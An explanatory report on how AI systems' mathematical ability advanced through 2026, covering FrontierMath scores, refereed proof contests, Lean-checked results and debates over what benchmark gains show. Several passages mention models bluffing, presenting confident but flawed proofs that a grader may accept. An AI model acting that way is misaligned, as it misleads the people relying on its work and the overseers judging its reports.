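In the third batch, which First Proof (2026) reported on October 14, wrong answers received negative marks, so a system scored higher by giving no answer than by giving a wrong one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36 in total. A new version of ProofCouncil, built mainly on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Each problem was solved by at least one system.

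*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, a harness from Anthropic, declined to submit five of its ten answers and got three of the other five right. The models of early 2025 had almost never withheld an answer. A system built on the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, solved none of the problems. Referees judged that only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations.

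### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean prevents the bluffs that worried Burnham because it rejects unproved steps, however confidently they are worded. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) had AI systems attempt 353 open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, using Lean to check the proofs. Their best system settled nine. A much simpler one, in which a language model writes a formal proof, Lean checks it and the model tries again if it fails, settled the same nine, but at a higher cost on the hardest ones.

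In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results on long-standing problems, with Lean proofs. The results included counterexamples that settled two more of Erdős's problems. A mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original question (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but readers can then accept the proof without trusting the model.

OpenAI's much larger release in October was less uniform. Leech and colleagues counted 372 results, of which 42% had complete Lean proofs. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three results and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues describe repairs as normal in research mathematics.

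Leech and colleagues class only 78 of the 372 results (21%) as counterexamples, where a single case can settle the question. Most of the results are general proofs, which extrapolating from small cases cannot produce.

Burnham and the MathArena team found in early 2025 that models were weak at proof, but the best systems of late 2026 can produce long, original and valid proofs. These systems still write and cite poorly, and they fail on most of the open problems people give them.

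### How the models improved

Only part of the explanation is public. Google has said that it used AlphaProof's output, in which Lean had checked every step, to help train Deep Think, which writes in ordinary language. *DeepSeekMath-V2*, published four months after the 2025 IMO, describes DeepSeek's method for training a model to grade proofs. ProofCouncil's code is open, and its October score shows that repeated checking can improve on what a model does alone.

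OpenAI has said much less about training. It describes the system behind its 2025 IMO result as a general-purpose reasoning model. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) says that the company began training a new internal model on August 28, and that within weeks the model had solved more than 100 open problems, including a famous one about the equations of fluid flow.

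OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced the October release, puts the average computation per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking and gives statistics on the number of problems attempted. It does not explain what the training rewarded, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI built a grader that is hard to bluff, trained the model on proofs that Lean could check, or found some other way around the problem Burnham described.

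## What a higher benchmark score does and does not show

In a hypothetical example, two models each answer 30 out of 100 problems correctly, but the first has a sound argument for 28 of its answers and the second for only 15. The first would score almost twice as high as the second if the test required proofs. If the second model's next version guessed ten more formulas correctly, it would score 40 and appear better at mathematics than the first.

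FrontierMath scores don't show how many of a model's arguments are sound, so a reader can't tell which of these two models a real one resembles. Epoch does have some indirect evidence about what the scores measure.

### What made problems hard for Deep Think

When Epoch AI built Tiers 1–3, it asked the problems' authors to rate, from 1 to 5, how much background knowledge, precise execution and creativity each problem needed. For its Deep Think report, it compared these ratings with the model's results.

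| Rating | Correlation with Deep Think's success | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Background | −0.22 | below 0.00001 |
| Precision | −0.24 | below 0.00001 |
| Creativity | −0.09 | 0.07 |

The negative signs mean that Deep Think did worse on problems with higher ratings. All three correlations are weak. Judging by their squares, background accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in success, precision for roughly 6% and creativity for under 1%. If creativity ratings had no connection with success, chance would still produce a correlation at least as strong as −0.09 about 7% of the time.

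Burnham concluded that Deep Think's progress on FrontierMath came mainly from greater mathematical knowledge, applied more precisely. The correlations fit that explanation but can't establish it, because they describe which problems were hard for one model, not how it differed from earlier models. They also don't show that Deep Think lacked creativity. A model that was bad at creative work should have done clearly worse on the problems rated as needing the most creativity, unless the ratings were unreliable or the model had some way around the creative step.

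Wide reading can let a model solve a problem with less creativity than the problem's author thought it required. The author may not know that part of the work is already in print, as with the 2011 preprint that helped GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent solved 14 FrontierMath problems that no other model had solved in Epoch's collection of test runs, and Burnham attributed this to its ability to search the web.

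The results on one of Dan Romik's test problems are harder to explain this way. Deep Think failed on the problem, but o3-mini, an older and smaller model, had solved it. This amazed Romik, who thought the problem needed more creative leaps than the one Deep Think solved.

### The argument over o3's 25%

OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25% on FrontierMath months before it released the model. According to Epoch AI, the best models had solved less than 2% of the problems when the benchmark launched. David Matolcsi writes in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that the news alarmed him. He asked Epoch's Elliot Glazer about it, who was also shocked and expected o3 to easily win a gold medal at the IMO.

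By March 2025 Matolcsi thought both of them had read too much into the number. He couldn't try o3 yet, but he could try o3-mini, which OpenAI reported had scored even higher, at 32%, when it used Python. As far as he knew, o3-mini could not solve any recent IMO problem. On KöMaL, a Hungarian high-school contest, it did somewhat worse than he had done in ninth grade.

o3-mini failed a KöMaL problem about a grasshopper that jumps around on the positive whole numbers and lands on each exactly once. Students had to decide whether the lengths of its jumps can also include every positive whole number exactly once. They can, and a proof can build the route in stages. The grasshopper jumps to a number far beyond any it has visited, then back to the smallest number it has missed. It jumps far out again, and from there makes a jump of the smallest length it has not yet used. If it goes far enough out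 each time, no number or length repeats, and by continuing forever it covers every number and every length. Four ninth graders and one eighth grader solved the problem in the contest. o3-mini got even the yes-or-no answer wrong every time Matolcsi tried it.

Matolcsi blamed the format of FrontierMath for the discrepancy. He had helped choose problems for contests with numerical answers and found it surprisingly hard to come up with creative ones. He argued that the main idea of an AIME problem is almost always obvious to someone who has seen enough similar problems, which leaves only the calculation. He suspected that many FrontierMath problems were like this too, despite the problem writers' efforts. If a new model scored 60%, he wrote, he could not tell whether it had advanced by one school year at proofs or had reached the level of a researcher.

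He also pointed out that OpenAI reported a score of 28% for o3-mini on the hardest of the three tiers, almost the same as its score on the whole set. If the tiers measured mathematical ability, the score should have fallen more. This part of his argument is weaker, because models did much worse on the hardest tier than on the easiest in Epoch's own tests.

The 25% was also hard to reproduce. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch measured it at about 10%. Epoch had found a similar gap for o3-mini. Among the possible reasons it gave were that OpenAI used better scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts), that OpenAI allowed more computation, and that Epoch tested on the full set of problems. A FrontierMath contributor who commented on the essay thought most of the o3-mini gap arose because OpenAI tested its best internal version while Epoch tested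 the public one. If so, both scores could be accurate, but only Epoch's was for a model that people could use.

OpenAI's role in FrontierMath gave people another reason for suspicion. It paid for the benchmark and has the statements and solutions for 247 of the original 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 30 of the 50 in Tier 4, while most other developers have only the twelve public samples. A company with that access could train a model on the problems. It could also keep whichever training methods raised the score, without showing the model any answers.

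Epoch holds back the remaining problems, which allows a rough check of whether access helps. In October 2025 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro twice on 48 Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* update reports that the model solved eight of them at least once, and that five of the eight were among the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. If access gave a large advantage, the model would have solved a greater share of the other 28. Eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small advantage, and the result is not evidence about o3.

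### Evidence of ability, with or without a proof

Mathematicians who used the models had different impressions of them. Scientific American reported that o4-mini astonished mathematicians at a 2025 meeting in Berkeley connected with FrontierMath, but Daniel Litt tested o3 and o4-mini and found bluffing and flawed proofs. Epoch also held a competition at MIT, where about forty outstanding undergraduates and subject experts, in eight teams, had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that o4-mini beat the average team, but not the combined results of all eight.

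These findings are compatible, because people who want only an answer don't have to look for gaps in the argument.

Mathematicians also often guess a general statement from examples before trying to prove it, and the guess can be the harder part. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes Litt's remark that finding the statements of crucial lemmas, the smaller results on which a proof depends, is often much harder than proving them. A model that regularly guesses true formulas would be valuable to anyone who could prove them.

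Random guessing can't account for many right answers on FrontierMath either. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Burnham notes that the answers are typically large whole numbers or complicated symbolic expressions, so random guesses are almost never right. A model that correctly answers a problem it has not seen before must have found something true about the problem, even if it can't justify what it found.

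This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the scores altogether, but Matolcsi's complaint was narrower. He wanted to predict how models would do on problems that need proofs, which depends partly on whether they can prove the answers they guess.

### From 29% to 94%

By October 2025 the best score in a single run on Tiers 1–3 was 29%. To find out how many of the problems the models of the time could solve at all, Burnham ran GPT-5 on the 290 private problems 32 times and counted a problem as solved if any run got it right. The share solved was 35% after two runs, 39% after four, 45% after 16 and 46% after all 32. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, and he estimated that the share would never reach 50%. He then picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each, but it solved none of them.

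Adding every run of every model that Epoch had on file brought the total to 57%. Burnham guessed that even running all of those models endlessly would leave it below 70%. But he found it plausible that a new model would score 70% in the first half of 2026, as Epoch had projected.

He also said beforehand how he would interpret such a score. He would count it as a meaningful advance in capability if many of the gains came from problems that no model had ever solved. If the gains came from problems that some model had already solved, he would conclude only that models had become more reliable.

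Progress was faster than the projection. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. Two articles from The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* and *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, report Epoch's 2026 results on the harder Tier 4. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the September figure.

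| Date | Score | Problems | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | under 2% | Original set | Best of several |
| October 2025 | 29% | Tiers 1–3 | GPT-5 and Deep Think |
| October 2025 | 13% | Tier 4 | GPT-5 Pro |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% | FrontierMath | Best available |
| January 2026 | 31% | Tier 4 | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Mid-2026 | 87% | Tiers 1–3, revised | Claude Fable 5 |
| Mid-2026 | 88% | Tier 4, revised | Claude Fable 5 |
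| September 2026 | 94% | FrontierMath | Best available |

If the problems had stayed the same, a model that solved 94% of them would have solved some that no model had solved by October 2025, amounting to at least 37% of the full set. Under Burnham's test, that would be new capability. But Burnham allowed for errors in only 10% of the problems, and Epoch's June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42%. Some problems that had seemed out of reach may have had wrong answers recorded in the benchmark.

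Even a score of 94% does not show how the model found its answers. The evidence that models had learned to write proofs came instead from the 2025 IMO, First Proof's referees and the theorems of 2026.

### Whether the warning misled people

Glazer's prediction of an easy gold medal was wrong about o3, but another OpenAI model reached the gold standard in July 2025. Anyone who had treated o3's 25% score as a sign that a gold medal was coming would have been only a few months early. The forecasters in the survey that Epoch reviewed knew o3's announced score, and their median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right.

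People who expected AI to remain better at finding answers than at producing new mathematics made worse forecasts. In August 2025 Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, predicted that FrontierMath scores would reach 32% by the end of 2026, and he now says he expected too little. He had also thought the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights might be larger. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem, on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, by December 2027. By his account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

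Litt was also cautious in a July 2025 comment quoted by Willison (2025). He called an IMO gold medal immensely impressive but wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. He noted that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years, but he allowed that some or all of the obstacles he saw might soon disappear. Sixteen months later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models, as *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts.

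The warning about shortcuts does not fully explain the low forecasts. In December 2024, before Burnham or Matolcsi had published on the subject, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey on when AI would solve an open problem of that kind, and their median estimate was about 2054. Todd does not mention Burnham's work as a reason for his own forecast. Burnham himself expected FrontierMath scores to rise quickly, and Matolcsi concluded that nobody could reliably predict how gains on FrontierMath would carry over to proofs.

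Still, Todd's admission shows that an accurate description of current models can lead to a bad forecast. The evidence for a gap between answers and proofs did not show how long the gap would last, and developers had strong reasons to try to close it.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Epoch responded to rising scores by building tests from unsolved problems. In January 2026 it launched FrontierMath: Open Problems with 14 problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. A model can't recall a solution to one of these problems, because nobody has found one. The mathematicians who contributed the problems rated in advance how important a solution would be, from moderately interesting to a breakthrough, so that nobody could play down a success afterwards.

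A program still checks the answers. One problem asks for a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows. This is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Nobody knew of one that size. Finding one is hard, but a computer can quickly check a proposed grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, and a grid that passes is a complete solution.

Other problems ask for a construction that works for every whole number. For these, the program runs the model's algorithm on a selection of difficult cases, so a method that relies on an unproved pattern could pass. Epoch AI describes success on these problems as strong evidence of a general solution. It also warned at the launch that a model might succeed through an enormous computer search or by finding an overlooked result that already contained most of the solution.

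The first models Epoch tried, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, could generally solve related problems with known solutions but made little progress on the open ones. Sometimes they recognized that a problem was open and gave up. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* later announced that AI had settled a conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson. Brian had placed the problem in the lowest category of importance, and Epoch has since dropped it as not notable enough.

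The benchmark had grown to 50 problems by the end of July. In August Epoch AI provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher credited a solution to three people and Claude. Another problem asks for a polynomial with a particular kind of symmetry. One of its solvers said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch first credited that solution to humans. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that people probably would not have solved without AI, and changed the status of several problems.

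FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch launched the same month, requires complete proofs, so a model gets no credit for a formula it can't prove, even if the formula fits every case it has tried. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, chose 68 unsolved conjectures that he considered especially difficult and interesting. The model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, with one attempt, a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

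The oldest of the conjectures concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different total. Erdős asked how small the largest number in such a set of n numbers can be. The first n powers of 2, starting from 1, form such a set, and their largest number is 2^(n−1). For four numbers that is 8, but the set 3, 5, 6, 7 also works and its largest number is 7. Mathematicians had found larger sets whose largest number is about 0.22 × 2^n. Erdős conjectured that there is a limit to this improvement, so that for some positive constant c the largest number is always at least c × 2^n.

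GPT-6 Astra disproved this. Its proof shows that for any constant, however small, some large set is a counterexample. Lean could confirm the answer by checking the proof, but a program that checked only examples could not, because any finite list of sets is consistent with some small enough constant.

That solution cost $405, so it did not count towards the score. Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures (3%) within the budget, and the other four models tested solved none. With repeated attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

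A low score here can understate a model's mathematical ability, because the model also has to translate its argument into Lean. In an extreme example from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to prove a deep result that the ordinary-language version could cite.

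A Lean proof also doesn't show how original its ideas are. In July 2026 Epoch AI judged that even the most impressive AI results so far had used known techniques. Experts will have to study the new proofs to find out whether that has changed.

Fixed lists of problems also let readers count failures, which company announcements often leave out. OpenAI's October release is a partial exception. Leech and colleagues report that its 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of roughly 9%, compared with the 45% that OpenAI had announced earlier. The release also included solutions to many of the problems on Bloom's list. By October 29, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page, 17 of the 68 had solutions from some source. Future models may be trained on those solutions, and Epoch's remedy is to compare them only on the problems still open when their training data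 ended.
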